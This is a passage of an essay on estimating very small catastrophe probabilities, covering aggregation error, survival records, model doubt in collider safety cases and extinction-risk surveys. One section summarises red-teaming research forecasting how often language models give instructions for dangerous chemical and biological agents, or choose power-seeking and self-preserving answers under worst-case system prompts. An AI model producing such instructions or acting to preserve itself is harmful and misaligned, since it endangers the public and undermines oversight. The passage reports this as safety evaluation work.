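Researchers outside launch safety call the discrepancy aggregation error. Mosleh and Bier (1992), in *On Decomposition and Aggregation Error in Estimation*, found that how finely an analyst divides a quantity, and how she recombines the parts, can change the estimate significantly. *Aggregation Error in Bayesian Analysis of Reliability Systems* calls such errors almost inevitable and describes component-level analysis as more accurate but more expensive. The claim about accuracy is fair when the analyst knows something about the components, but not in the example above, where the finer analysis mainly adds 100 copies of an arbitrary assumption.

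Azaiez (2009), in *Aggregation in Decision Problems*, gives an exact condition for the levels to agree. The example is a firm that accepts a request only if every expert on a panel approves it. The experts review requests in order, and each sees only those the previous expert approved. The imaginary cases in the priors must follow the same path, so the number one expert has approved must equal the total number the next expert has seen. Azaiez considers this condition so restrictive that perfect agreement is nearly impossible in practice.

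But an analyst who chooses the priors deliberately can meet the condition. For the system with 100 components, she can divide the half failure in the Jeffreys prior equally, giving each component 0.005 of an imaginary failure. She then sets the imaginary successes to decrease from 0.995 for the first component to 0.5 for the last, as Azaiez requires. After 50 clean tests, each component has a failure probability of about 0.0099%, and the system has one of 0.98%. She would still get 0.98% for the system if she split it into 1,000 components and divided the same half failure among them.

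Philipson (2008) proposes a procedure that makes the averages and variances at the two levels consistent, though he says the problem can't be resolved entirely. Kim instead treats the possible outcomes of a test as categories in one distribution, with a single prior over all of them. This guarantees agreement between levels, but the analyst still has to choose the prior sensibly. If she adds half an imaginary trial for each of 100 ways to fail and half a trial for success, the system's failure probability after 50 clean tests is about 50%. If she instead divides half a trial among all the ways to fail, it is again 0.98%.

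Guarro describes a top-down approach that some launch analysts prefer. They start with the record of whole rockets. He considers 1% to 10% per mission a reasonable range for the failure probability of a typical medium or heavy launcher certified by the US government. The analysts then divide this risk among subsystems according to how often each is likely to fail relative to the others, which requires additional assumptions because there are many ways to divide it. The alternative was to take component failure rates from handbooks and adjust them for the vibration and heat of a launch, using multipliers that nobody had properly validated. Those predictions were too low, sometimes by a factor of ten or more. So working from the parts up can also produce an estimate that is far too small if the numbers for the parts come from gentler conditions.

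When analysts have tests of both a whole system and its components, they can combine the results in one model. *Advances in Data Combination, Analysis and Collection for System Reliability Assessment* (2007) does this for a three-component system, using 10 system tests and 20 component tests, and finds that the component tests improve what is known about the system.

In estimating the risk of a catastrophe, the scenarios correspond to components, since any one of them is enough to cause it. If the estimator has a view about the total risk, she can divide it among the scenarios, so a longer list makes each share smaller. If she knows nothing about the individual scenarios, estimating each one separately only adds more prior assumptions.

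An estimator may have evidence about the specific event. Botts (2025), in *Bayesian Statistics*, points out that many modern systems never fail in testing, which makes their reliability hard to estimate with classical statistics. He recommends choosing a prior that matches what the engineers already believe, based on expert opinion, simulations or earlier experiments. The prior then includes that evidence in the estimate, and a critic can ask what justifies the imaginary failures it adds.

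### Two hundred thousand years of survival

A longer record helps a lot. If the earlier example had 10,000 years without the disaster instead of 100, Laplace's rule would give a probability of about 1% for the next century instead of 50%.

Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used a very long record in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019). Homo sapiens has existed for at least 200,000 years, so natural causes have had at least that many years in which to wipe it out. If the yearly risk were 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving this long would be

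(1 − 1/14,000)^200,000 ≈ 0.0000006

which is less than one in a million. If it were 1 in 87,000, the chance would be about 10%. They conclude that the yearly risk is almost certainly below the first figure and probably below the second. Using the longer record of the whole genus Homo, they get a probable bound of 1 in 870,000.

These are upper bounds, so the probability of natural extinction could be well below 1 in 87,000. The bound is still very informative because it covers all natural causes together, including asteroids, supervolcanoes, natural pandemics and causes nobody has thought of. Suppose the assessor lists 20 natural ways for humanity to die out and gives each a floor of 0.5% per century. Her total is 10% per century, and at that rate the chance of surviving 2,000 centuries would be less than one in 10⁹¹. Humanity's survival record shows that most of her numbers are far too high,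 even if she can't tell which.

Humanity's survival so far can be misleading evidence about extinction risk, though, because nobody would be around to study the record if humanity had died out 50,000 years ago. Suppose any species needs 200,000 years to produce scientists. Then every species with scientists will look back on at least 200,000 years of survival, whether natural extinction is rare or its ancestors were extraordinarily lucky. Statisticians call this an observer selection effect. In the extreme case, someone who takes the existence of observers as given learns nothing about the extinction rate from the length of the record.

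Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors consider this kind of bias and conclude that it is unlikely to affect their bounds. They also compare the bounds with evidence less affected by it, such as the extinction rates of other mammals and the lifespans of other hominin species. Humans could have observed the fossils of other mammal species whether those species died out quickly or lasted, and a typical one seems to survive for about a million years. That fits a low natural extinction risk for humans, provided they aren't much more fragile than other mammals. I expect them to be less fragile, given how widely they have spread.

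The bound doesn't apply to dangers that earlier humans didn't face, a limit the authors acknowledge for nuclear and biological warfare. The 200,000 years without an engineered pandemic can't be counted as 200,000 yearly trials, because for nearly all of that time nobody could have engineered one. The record of human survival also doesn't give the same kind of bound for disasters that kill a large part of humanity but leave survivors.

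### Extrapolating from smaller events

Some catastrophes have never happened, but smaller events of the same kind happen often. Earthquakes become roughly ten times rarer with each increase of one in magnitude, so seismologists can estimate how often a region will have a large one by counting small ones. Chau's opponents can use the same reasoning to defend a probability estimate for an unprecedented disaster, if they can measure how quickly disasters become rarer with size.

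Suppose a certain kind of accident happens once a decade, and accidents ten times as large are ten times rarer. An accident a thousand times as large should happen about once in 10,000 years, a chance of about 1% per century. If each tenfold increase in size makes accidents a hundred times rarer, the chance falls to about 0.001% per century. Data on smaller accidents can help show which pattern holds, whereas a universal minimum of 1% would give the same estimate in both cases. The extrapolation fails if something limits the size of the largest accidents, or if large ones have causes that small ones don't share.

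*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) applies this idea to AI systems. A developer may test a language model on a thousand queries before releasing it to users who will send billions. If none of the thousand responses is harmful, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1/1,002 that the next one will be, whatever the harmful behaviour is. The paper gets more information from each query by measuring its elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model would respond to it harmfully, even if the response it actually gives is harmless.

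To estimate how the highest elicitation probability increases with the number of queries, they then take the ten highest values in the test set, transform each value p into −log(−log p), and fit a straight line relating these scores to the logarithm of how rare such queries are. Under this fit, −log p for the worst query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

Suppose that the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability p of one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has one in 10,000. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from about 13.8 to about 9.2. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, the worst query in 10,000 has a probability of about 1 in 460, and the worst in 100,000 about 1 in 60. A tester who sampled one response to each of the first 1,000 queries would very probably have seen nothing wrong.

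The main experiment tested forecasts of whether several 2024 models from the AI company Anthropic would give instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 queries per substance. Each forecast used between 100 and 1,000 of them and was checked against sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts of the highest probability that any single query would elicit the instructions were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the transformed values, had an average error of 2.4. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the paper's method.

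They also forecast the probability that at least one response in a large set would be harmful. This can be high even when each query is very unlikely to produce a harmful response. If each of 500,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing one, at least one harmful response is 99.3% likely. Combining small probabilities is legitimate here because someone has measured them and users do send that many queries.

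Another experiment used 100,000 system prompts, the instructions a developer gives a model before users interact with it. It tested forecasts of how likely the model would be, under the worst of these prompts, to choose power-seeking, self-preserving or similar answers to multiple-choice questions. The forecast probabilities were off by 0.05 on average, but by 0.14 in the cases where no prompt in the test set had made the bad answer more likely than not. Developers most need a forecast in those cases. The simpler method's error there was 0.18, so the improvement was modest. The paper includes the caveat that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match its behaviour elsewhere.

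The forecasts cover sets of queries at most about a thousand times larger than the test set, which is far fewer than the billions of queries a popular model receives. They also assume that users send the same kinds of queries as the testers, while real attackers change their approach when one fails. Because each forecast relies on only ten values, an unusual test set can make it inaccurate.

Two harmful behaviours that never appear in 1,000 of a model's responses can get very different forecasts, depending on how close the model came to producing each. An assessor could look for similar near misses in other fields, such as small outbreaks that might have become pandemics. If a scenario has no measurable smaller versions, the assessor has no data to extrapolate from. She can still use evidence about how the disaster would happen, but the number of years without one is no substitute for that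 evidence.

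## Allowing for the chance that the analysis is wrong

Scientists have calculated the risk of some catastrophes, so an assessor doesn't have to guess it or estimate it from the number of years without one. But the calculation may contain a mistake, and if it gives a very small probability, the chance of a mistake can matter more than the result. This is a good reason to give a higher number than the calculation does. How much higher depends partly on how likely the catastrophe would be if the calculation were wrong, and people often assume a value for that without evidence.

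### The formula

Ord and colleagues imagine a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The scientists behind it have worked out how probable the catastrophe is if their argument is sound. They can allow for errors in parts of the argument but not for every error in the whole, since that would take a further argument, which could also be wrong. If X means that the catastrophe happens and A means that the argument is sound, then

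P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

The report gives only P(X given A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. The reader has to supply the model doubt, P(not A), which is the probability that the argument or calculation behind the estimate is wrong. She also has to supply P(X given not A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is flawed. This can be called the "fallback probability" because it is the credence she falls back on when the argument fails.

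For a report that looks very solid, the paper sets both of these numbers at one in a thousand:

0.999 × 0.000000001 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The formula gives a probability of just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure. If the catastrophe happened, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 that the argument had been flawed. The probability would barely change if the scientists had called the catastrophe impossible, because the second term would still be one in a million. The formula goes further than Cromwell's rule, which only excludes zero, by producing a specific estimate, provided the reader can defend the two numbers she puts in.

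Doubt about an analysis moves the estimate towards the fallback probability, so it raises it only when the fallback is higher than the analysis's own figure. Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, an error could just as well make an estimate too high as too low. But almost any fallback probability is higher than the scientists' figure of one in a billion, so here doubt raises the estimate. With a report that gives 10%, the same two numbers would lower the estimate slightly, to 9.99%.

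### How often arguments are flawed

Ord and colleagues use journal retraction rates to estimate roughly how likely an analysis is to be wrong. In MEDLINE, a large database of biomedical research, the raw rate was about 6 in 100,000. A statistical model suggested that it would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so Ord and colleagues treat the rate as a lower bound on serious flaws. It is a loose guide to the reliability of a physics safety review, because some retractions are for misconduct and they think the hard sciences may be less prone to error.

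They get a better grip on the problem by asking what exactly could be wrong. An argument needs an adequate theory (T), an adequate model of the particular situation (M) and correct calculations (C). "Adequate" means accurate enough for the purpose, so Newton's mechanics can be adequate even though it isn't strictly true. If calculation errors are independent of the other two kinds, then

P(A) = P(T) × P(M given T) × P(C)

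A reader who is 99.9% sure of the theory, 99% sure of the model and 99% sure of the calculations should be about 97.9% sure of the argument, which leaves a 2.1% chance that it is flawed. Checking the theory further would hardly reduce that doubt, since nearly all of it comes from the model and the calculations.

There are examples of each kind of failure. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the relevant theory, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because the theory itself was incomplete. Nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which generates heat inside the Earth.

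The paper bases its estimate of arithmetic slips on hospitals, where staff get the dose wrong in about 1–2% of drug administrations despite having every reason to be careful. Risk analysts are probably better at arithmetic and have more time to check it, but the authors doubt that they are better by many orders of magnitude. Their educated guess is 1 error in 1,000 simple calculations. Not every error matters. In a sample of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results had errors, but these were largely rounding and transcription errors, which presumably didn't change most of the conclusions.

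### The collider cases

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven, some people feared that it might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists used collisions between cosmic rays to argue that the probability was below 2 in a billion per year of operation. Their argument had around 30 steps. Ord and colleagues calculate that if each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere in the argument would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the figure the physicists gave.

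In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the safety case. It had overlooked an observer selection effect, like the one that complicates humanity's survival record. They corrected for the effect and concluded that the risk from accelerators was below one in a trillion per year.

This episode is usually cited as a warning that models can be wrong, and rightly, since careful physicists missed a gap in an argument about the end of the world. But it also bears on the fallback probability. Repairing the flaw produced a bound about 2,000 times lower than the old one. A flawed argument for safety can still have a true conclusion. One example can't show how often that happens, but it counts against treating the discovery of a flaw as a sign of danger.

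The later worry about the Large Hadron Collider was that it might make black holes. A safety analysis by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave several layers of argument, each partly covering the chance that the one before it was wrong. They argued first that any such black hole would evaporate almost at once. If that was wrong, a stable black hole would very probably keep its electric charge, and charged ones made by cosmic rays would already have stopped inside the Earth and done any damage they could. If black holes could be both stable and neutral, either they would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will otherwise last, or those made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

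For illustration, Ord and colleagues set an acceptable limit of 1,000 expected deaths among the 6.5 billion people then alive. The probability of disaster then has to stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. They assume only a 1 in 10,000 chance that the safety analysis is wrong, which they consider generous to the physicists. The probability of disaster if it is wrong must then be below 0.15%, and they think it would be "overly bold" to put it that low without a substantive argument. They concluded that the safety report shouldn't be treated as final.

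The conclusion depends almost entirely on the fallback probability. At 50% the expected death toll would be 325,000. At one in a thousand it would be 650, which is within the limit, and at one in a million it would be less than one. The paper acknowledges that few people have much idea what the probability should be. It is fair to ask the operators of a collider to show that it is low, since they are proposing to take the risk. But putting the burden of proof on them doesn't make 0.15%, or any higher number, a reasonable credence.

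The same paper answers the complaint that its method would forbid everything, including dropping a pencil. A falling pencil has no plausible way to destroy the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to lead to disaster, and the two possibilities cancel out.

### What to fall back on

The table keeps the report's one in a billion and the model doubt of one in a thousand, and changes only the fallback probability.

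| Probability of disaster if the argument is flawed | Resulting estimate | Share that comes from the possible flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 | More than 99.99% |
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 99.99% |
| One in a thousand | About one in a million | 99.9% |
| One in a million | About 1 in 500 million | 50% |
| One in a billion | One in a billion | 0.1% |

In the top row, the scientists' figure barely affects the estimate. If they lowered it from one in a billion to one in a trillion, the estimate would still be about 1 in 2,000, because nearly all of it comes from multiplying the 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis is wrong by the 50% chance of catastrophe if it is. Someone may have chosen that 50% only because they had no idea what else to put.

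Sometimes 50% is the right probability to use if the analysis is wrong. Scott Alexander's 2010 post *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* describes an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. Alexander wouldn't be nearly that confident, because a political scientist may have misunderstood something or a programmer may have left a bug in the code. If the model is worthless, he falls back on what he would have believed without it, which for a two-candidate race is roughly 50% (he notes that incumbents usually do better). If there is a one in a thousand chance that the model is worthless, the challenger's chance of winning is about 1 in 2,000.

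He contrasts this with a fair lottery that has a billion players, including Bob. Doubts about the lottery are no reason to think Bob more likely to win, just as doubts about a coin are no reason to think one particular jumbled sequence of tosses more likely, so his chance stays at one in a billion.

To use 50% as the fallback probability, the assessor would have to think the catastrophe would be as likely as not without the scientists' argument. She would never have believed that about most catastrophes on most lists. The fact that a catastrophe either happens or doesn't isn't enough to justify 50%, because the same is true of Bob's win.

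The post also gives a handy limit on how much an argument can achieve. If someone is 99% sure that an argument is sound, it can lower her credence in a disaster by a factor of 100 at most, however many zeros there are in the answer. Her credence can't fall below the 1% model doubt times the fallback probability, and if finding a flaw would put her back where she started, the fallback is simply her original credence. Someone who began at 10% can get down to 0.1%, and someone who began at one in a million can get down to one in 100 million. Both have allowed for the same 1% doubt. (Finding a flaw doesn't always put a person back where she started. If she learns that the scientists hid an alarming result, she should end up more worried than before.)

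When an analysis might be wrong, a base rate is often the best fallback. Suppose a study gives a dam a one in a billion chance of failing this year, and an engineer thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the study is flawed. If similar dams fail at a rate of 1 in 10,000 per year, her estimate should be about 1 in 10 million. Anyone who disagrees can argue about which dams are similar. When there is no base rate, as with the colliders, an analyst can look for other arguments that would hold even if the first analysis were wrong, and consider what else would have to go wrong before anyone got hurt.

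### Weight on pessimistic models

Analysts often have several competing models rather than one argument that is either sound or flawed. For example, they can estimate the chance that a war will wipe out humanity by fitting different statistical curves to the death tolls of past wars and extending each curve to a war that kills everyone.

An analyst might fit ten models of extinction risk. Nine of them imply a risk of one in a trillion per year, and the tenth implies 1 in 10,000. She can't tell which is right, so she gives each a weight of 10% and takes the average, which is about 1 in 100,000. Almost all of that average comes from the tenth model. It would barely change if the other nine implied one in a billion or zero.

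Critics of high estimates for nuclear war and extinction object to this step. The analyst has no evidence that the tenth model deserves 10%; it got that weight because she happened to fit ten models. If she had fitted a hundred and only one had been pessimistic, it would have got 1%, and her estimate would have been ten times lower. Critics also argue that not knowing much about a risk isn't a reason to think it is high, since the true probability could be many orders of magnitude below one in a trillion as well as above it. Some of them therefore prefer the median of the models, which is one in a trillion.

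The reply is that the average is the right way to combine probabilities if the weights are really the analyst's credences. Someone with a 10% credence in a model that implies a risk of 1 in 10,000 can't consistently put the overall risk below 1 in 100,000. Models can imply risks far below one in a trillion, but this hardly affects the average. Lowering nine of the models from one in a trillion to zero takes less than one in a trillion off it, while raising one of them can add a great deal. The median can also be badly wrong. If four of the ten models implied a 50% risk and the other six implied one in a trillion, the median would still be one in a trillion, but anyone who gave the models equal credence should put the risk at 20%.

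So the reply works as a defence of averaging, but the critics are still right about the weights. Taking a median hides the disagreement without settling it. The analyst needs a reason for giving the pessimistic model a weight of 10% rather than 0.1%, because the lower weight would reduce the estimate to 1 in 10 million.

The data on past wars may not give her much of a reason either way. Two curves can fit every war on record about equally well and still give very different probabilities for a war far larger than any of them. A critic has the same problem, and can't use the good fit of the nine reassuring curves to dismiss the tenth.

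She can get further by working out what else the tenth model implies. Suppose it puts the chance of a war that kills at least a tenth of humanity at 1 in 1,000 per year. It then implies that one in ten such wars would kill everyone. She can judge that figure by asking how the fighting, or a famine after it, would reach people on remote islands or people with large stores of food. If she concludes that one in ten is far too high, she has a reason to lower the model's weight other than disliking its final answer. If she finds a believable route from a very large war to extinction, the weight is justified even though only one model in ten predicts extinction.

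### One doubt or seventeen

The formula deals with one argument at a time, but the assessor has 20 scenarios. She gave 17 of them 0.5% each with no evidence about any. She may justify this by saying there is a 0.5% chance that she has badly misunderstood the subject, in which case any of the 17 could happen.

This is a sensible doubt, but she has counted it 17 times. Let A now mean that her understanding of the subject is adequate and therefore none of the 17 scenarios will happen. One of them can happen only if A is false, and she has put the probability of that at 0.5%. So the probability that at least one of the 17 happens is at most 0.5%, however many she lists. Adding the 4% from the three scenarios she has evidence about gives a total of at most 4.5%, not 12.5%.

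Even 4.5% is a ceiling, because she reaches it only if one of the 17 disasters is certain to happen whenever she has misunderstood the subject. If she puts the chance of a disaster in that case at 10%, her doubt adds 0.05 points and the total is 4.05%. Dividing those 0.05 points equally gives each of the 17 about 0.003%, which is far below her floor but above zero.

It would be different if she had a separate argument against each scenario, each with its own 0.5% chance of being flawed. One might rest on a calculation of asteroid orbits and another on laboratory tests of a virus. An arithmetic slip in the first tells her nothing about the second, so these doubts may add up. With 17 independent arguments, the chance that at least one is flawed is

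1 − 0.995¹⁷ ≈ 8.2%

The 8.2% is the probability that she has made a mistake somewhere, not the probability of a catastrophe, so it doesn't support her original total. To get the probability of a catastrophe, she has to multiply each doubt by its fallback probability. If that is one in a thousand for every scenario, all 17 doubts together add less than 0.01 percentage points. The floors would add the full 8.5 points only if a flawed argument made catastrophe certain in every scenario.

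Real lists usually contain both shared and separate doubts, and splitting errors into theory, model and calculation helps to tell them apart. Several scenarios may rely on the same theory, whereas a typing error is normally confined to one calculation. If the assessor has a shared doubt of 0.3% about her theory and a separate doubt of 0.2% about each of the 17 calculations, together they add at most 0.3 + 17 × 0.2 = 3.7 points, for a total of 7.7%. This again assumes the worst value for every fallback probability.

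Shared errors make it more likely that several arguments for the same conclusion will all fail. Three independent safety arguments that each have a 1% chance of being flawed will all fail only once in a million cases. But if there is a 0.1% chance that they share a mistaken theory, the chance that all three fail is at least 0.1%, a thousand times higher. Three colleagues could have rechecked Kelvin's calculations without learning anything about radioactivity. An assessor who claims both that her doubts about the scenarios are separate and that her safety arguments have no common weakness should expect critics to check whether both claims can be true.

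A few questions help to tell shared doubts from separate ones:

- If she learned that she had been wrong about one scenario, would she raise her numbers for the others?
- Could a single discovery, or one afternoon with an expert, remove the doubt about many scenarios at once?
- Can she name the particular argument or calculation that might be wrong in each case?
- If someone divided one of the scenarios into two, would she have any more doubt than before?

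A yes to either of the first two questions, or a no to the third, suggests a shared doubt. The last question is a check on the arithmetic. If splitting a scenario in two gives her no new reason for doubt, the probabilities of the two halves should add up to the original probability.

The assessor would have particular trouble with the third question. She would need a model of each of the 17 scenarios to have separate doubts about each model, and she has none. She has only a general sense that she might be missing something, which is worth including once.

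## Asking people for very small probabilities

The assessor based her 0.5% figures on her own judgement. Many published estimates of catastrophic risk come from asking other people for theirs, and the answers depend heavily on how the question is asked. In one survey, asking about human extinction in a different way lowered the typical answer by a factor of 750,000.

### The same people give two answers

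The survey accompanied the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The participants included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to Bridget Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the institute. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate forecasts over short periods (up to two years). The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters.

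The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, largely from the UK and the US, who answered in percentages. Their medians fell between those of the two groups in the tournament. In a follow-up, the institute showed people from the same sample ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

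| Who answered, and how | Human extinction by 2100 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, percentages | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters, percentages | 1% | 0.38% |
| Public, percentages | 5% | 2% |
| Public, "1 in X" with examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The public's median fell by a factor of 750,000 for extinction from any cause and 600,000 for extinction caused by AI. (Retellings sometimes mix up the two columns. Comparing 5% with 1 in 30 million doubles the first gap.)

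The follow-up changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so it's unclear whether percentages alone inflate estimates of small risks. The respondents were also answering for a second time, and some may have guessed that the researchers wanted a different number. To separate the effects of format and examples, the institute would need to split respondents at random into four groups, two given percentages and two given "1 in X", with examples for one group of each. Readers who commented on the institute's announcement disagreed about what such an experiment would find. One expected the format to matter most, because people see odds in lotteries and percentages in elections. Another thought that a list of several very rare events would lower answers more than the format would.

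Denes-Raj and co-workers found in three experiments that wording alone affects judgement. An unlikely event seemed less likely to people when they saw its probability as 1 in 20 than as 10 in 200. But this doesn't explain the survey, and may make it more puzzling. If 1 in 20 feels smaller than 5 in 100, someone who wants to express the same feeling in the "1 in X" format should pick a larger probability, rather than one that is hundreds of thousands of times smaller.

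The examples do seem to have had some effect. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described a further test in an interview on episode *#200* of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). When the researchers removed the rarest examples from the list, several respondents chose the lowest number that remained. Karger wasn't sure whether they were badly calibrated or just wanted to say that the risk was very low. Either way, their number came from the list, so it's no better an estimate than a 1% from someone who thinks of 1% as the smallest percentage there is.

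Nobody has shown that either answer is right. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, so it has roughly a 1 in 13,000 chance of dying out in any 78-year period. Anyone who seriously believes 1 in 15 million must therefore think that humans are more than a thousand times safer than a typical mammal, and that nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and AI add almost no risk. That is possible, but it's doubtful that half the respondents had thought it through. The 5% answer has the opposite difficulty, because humanity has survived so long that nearly all of that risk would have to come from new dangers.

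### Experts and superforecasters

By the time of the 2024 interview, the institute hadn't tried the second format on experts or superforecasters. One of its employees, commenting in a personal capacity, expected it to affect them less, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A critic replied that a smaller effect could still be large. If the new format lowered the experts' answers by a factor of 10,000, far less than it lowered the public's, their 3% for AI would still become 3 in a million.

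A later project by the institute gives some reason to think that people who have studied the subject mean the probabilities they give. It brought together 22 people in two groups, one with a typical probability of 25% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 and the other with 0.1%. After perhaps 50 to 100 hours of work each, they understood each other's arguments well but had hardly changed their probabilities. Random slips wouldn't be that stable. The sceptics also said they would go from 0.1% to about 1% if an independent body concluded that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown, which implies a Bayes factor of about 10 for that finding. They used 0.1% as a credence, though we can't tell from this whether it was a better starting point than 0.001%.

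Tournament participants who gave high probabilities for one kind of catastrophe tended to give high ones for the others too. Karger suggested that some people see the world as fragile in general, or that the risks are linked, for instance because better AI could make biological attacks easier. But the same pattern would appear if people differed in the lowest probability they were willing to give. Someone who never goes below 1% will look more worried about nuclear war, pandemics and AI than someone who is willing to write one in a million.

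The Forecasting Research Institute is studying how best to ask people for very small probabilities. Pavel Atanasov led a large experiment on low probabilities, and Karger said in 2024 that some ways of asking were producing more accurate answers, though only a few hundred people had taken part by then. In 2025, the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* still listed better methods for low probabilities as future work, and no results appear to have come out since.

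### How random errors raise small numbers

A person can write down numbers that are far too high without any reluctance to go lower. Fintan Costello and Paul Watts proposed a model in 2014 in which people judge a probability by recalling past occasions and counting those on which the event happened. They sometimes misread a memory, so that they count an event that didn't happen or miss one that did. Call the chance of misreading any one memory d, and the true probability p. The person correctly counts a fraction 1 − d of the occasions with the event, and wrongly counts a fraction d of those without it:

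average estimate = p(1 − d) + (1 − p)d = (1 − 2d)p + d

When p is close to zero, the event is absent on almost every occasion, so nearly all the errors raise the estimate. The table gives the average estimate for two error rates.

| True probability | Average estimate, d = 0.5% | Average estimate, d = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.5% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 5.1% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 10.4% | 14% |
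| 50% | 50% | 50% |

An error rate of half a percent hardly matters for events with a 10% chance, but it makes a one-in-a-million event seem about 5,000 times as likely as it is. If the assessor's 17 scenarios each have a true probability of one in a million and she misreads memories at this rate, her estimates for them will add up to about 8.5 percentage points on average. The 0.5% floor contributed the same amount, even though here she applies no floor.

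The 0.5% is only an illustration, and nobody can infer someone's error rate from a single suspicious answer. It's also unclear what people recall when they think about a catastrophe that has never happened. They may count similar events or scenes from films.

The formula gives the average answer, and individual answers can differ considerably from it. Suppose someone recalls 100 occasions, none with the event, and has a 0.5% chance of misreading each one. There is a 61% chance that she makes no mistakes and answers zero, a 30% chance that she answers 1%, and a 9% chance that she answers 2% or more. In a large group of such people, the average answer would be 0.5% and the median would be zero. If those who got zero refused to write it and put 0.5% instead, the average would rise to about 0.8%, because reluctance to write zero adds to the effect of the errors.

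On a rival account, the Bayesian sampler, the same pull towards the middle is a sensible correction. People know they can recall only a few cases, so they adjust the count, much as Laplace's rule adds imaginary trials. With the Jeffreys prior, 100 occasions without the event also give an estimate of about 0.5%. Both accounts predict a straight line for average answers, so averages can't distinguish them. In some experiments people's answers move towards a value other than 50%, which neither account explains in its simplest form.

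Averaging many answers from the same person doesn't remove the bias, because the average settles near 0.5% rather than one in a million. A researcher who knew d could solve the equation for p, but when p is near zero, she would need to know d with implausible precision. If d is 0.50% and she measures it as 0.49%, her corrected estimate would be about 0.01%, a hundred times too high.

Averaging people's estimates can make things worse. Suppose everyone in a group would ideally say one in a million, but half give a number 1,000 times too high and half give one 1,000 times too low. Their average is about 0.05%, which is 500 times too high. In *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, Cooke (2026) examines a large set of expert forecasts with known outcomes and finds that the errors seem to be very fat-tailed, meaning that a few enormous misses account for much of the total. His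 simulations show that averages of such numbers may never stabilize, so adding more experts doesn't reliably fix the problem.

### Vivid dangers and humble answers

In the best-known study of judged risks, from 1978, Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people how many Americans die each year from each of 41 causes. People overestimated rare causes such as botulism and floods, and underestimated common ones such as heart disease. Random error would produce roughly this pattern, but it doesn't explain why people also gave higher estimates for dramatic causes than for quiet ones that kill about as many. The researchers gave everyone one true figure to start from, and those who learned the number of electrocutions gave lower estimates than those who learned the much larger number of traffic deaths. Reference figures also changed people's answers in the extinction survey, more than forty years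 later.

*Memory and Probability* explains judgements like these by how people recall things. Someone comparing "cause of death is flood" with "other causes" recalls floods easily because the question resembles them. Earthquakes come to mind less readily, although they are among the other causes. Memories that don't fit the question can also intrude, especially if they are similar to it.

Being able to picture an example affects people's judgments even when they know the statistics. *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* describes two experiments in which mock jurors read about a murder case with an incriminating DNA match. They took the defendant's claim of coincidence more seriously when they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would also match. Every entry on the assessor's list describes a disaster, so reading it makes that disaster easier for her to imagine, whether or not she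 learns any reason to expect it.

Some high answers reflect social convention more than an estimate of the risk. Karger recalled a podcast on which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she had to be an optimist about AI causing human extinction. The interviewer asked whether she meant there was no chance, and she replied that it wasn't zero, maybe 15%. She was apparently using 15% to mean "low". Ed, a fictional character of titotal's, uses 5% in a similar way.

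A 5% probability can be a bolder forecast than it sounds. Someone who assigns it to each of 1,000 unrelated disasters that might happen next year is predicting that about 50 of them will happen. A range, such as one in a million to 1%, would better express how little they know.

### When people answer too low

Avital Morris, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, says that people mostly ignore very unlikely events, as if they couldn't happen, but give them too much weight once someone asks about them. Dividing everyone's small numbers by a thousand, as the evidence so far might suggest, wouldn't correct the tendency to ignore these events.

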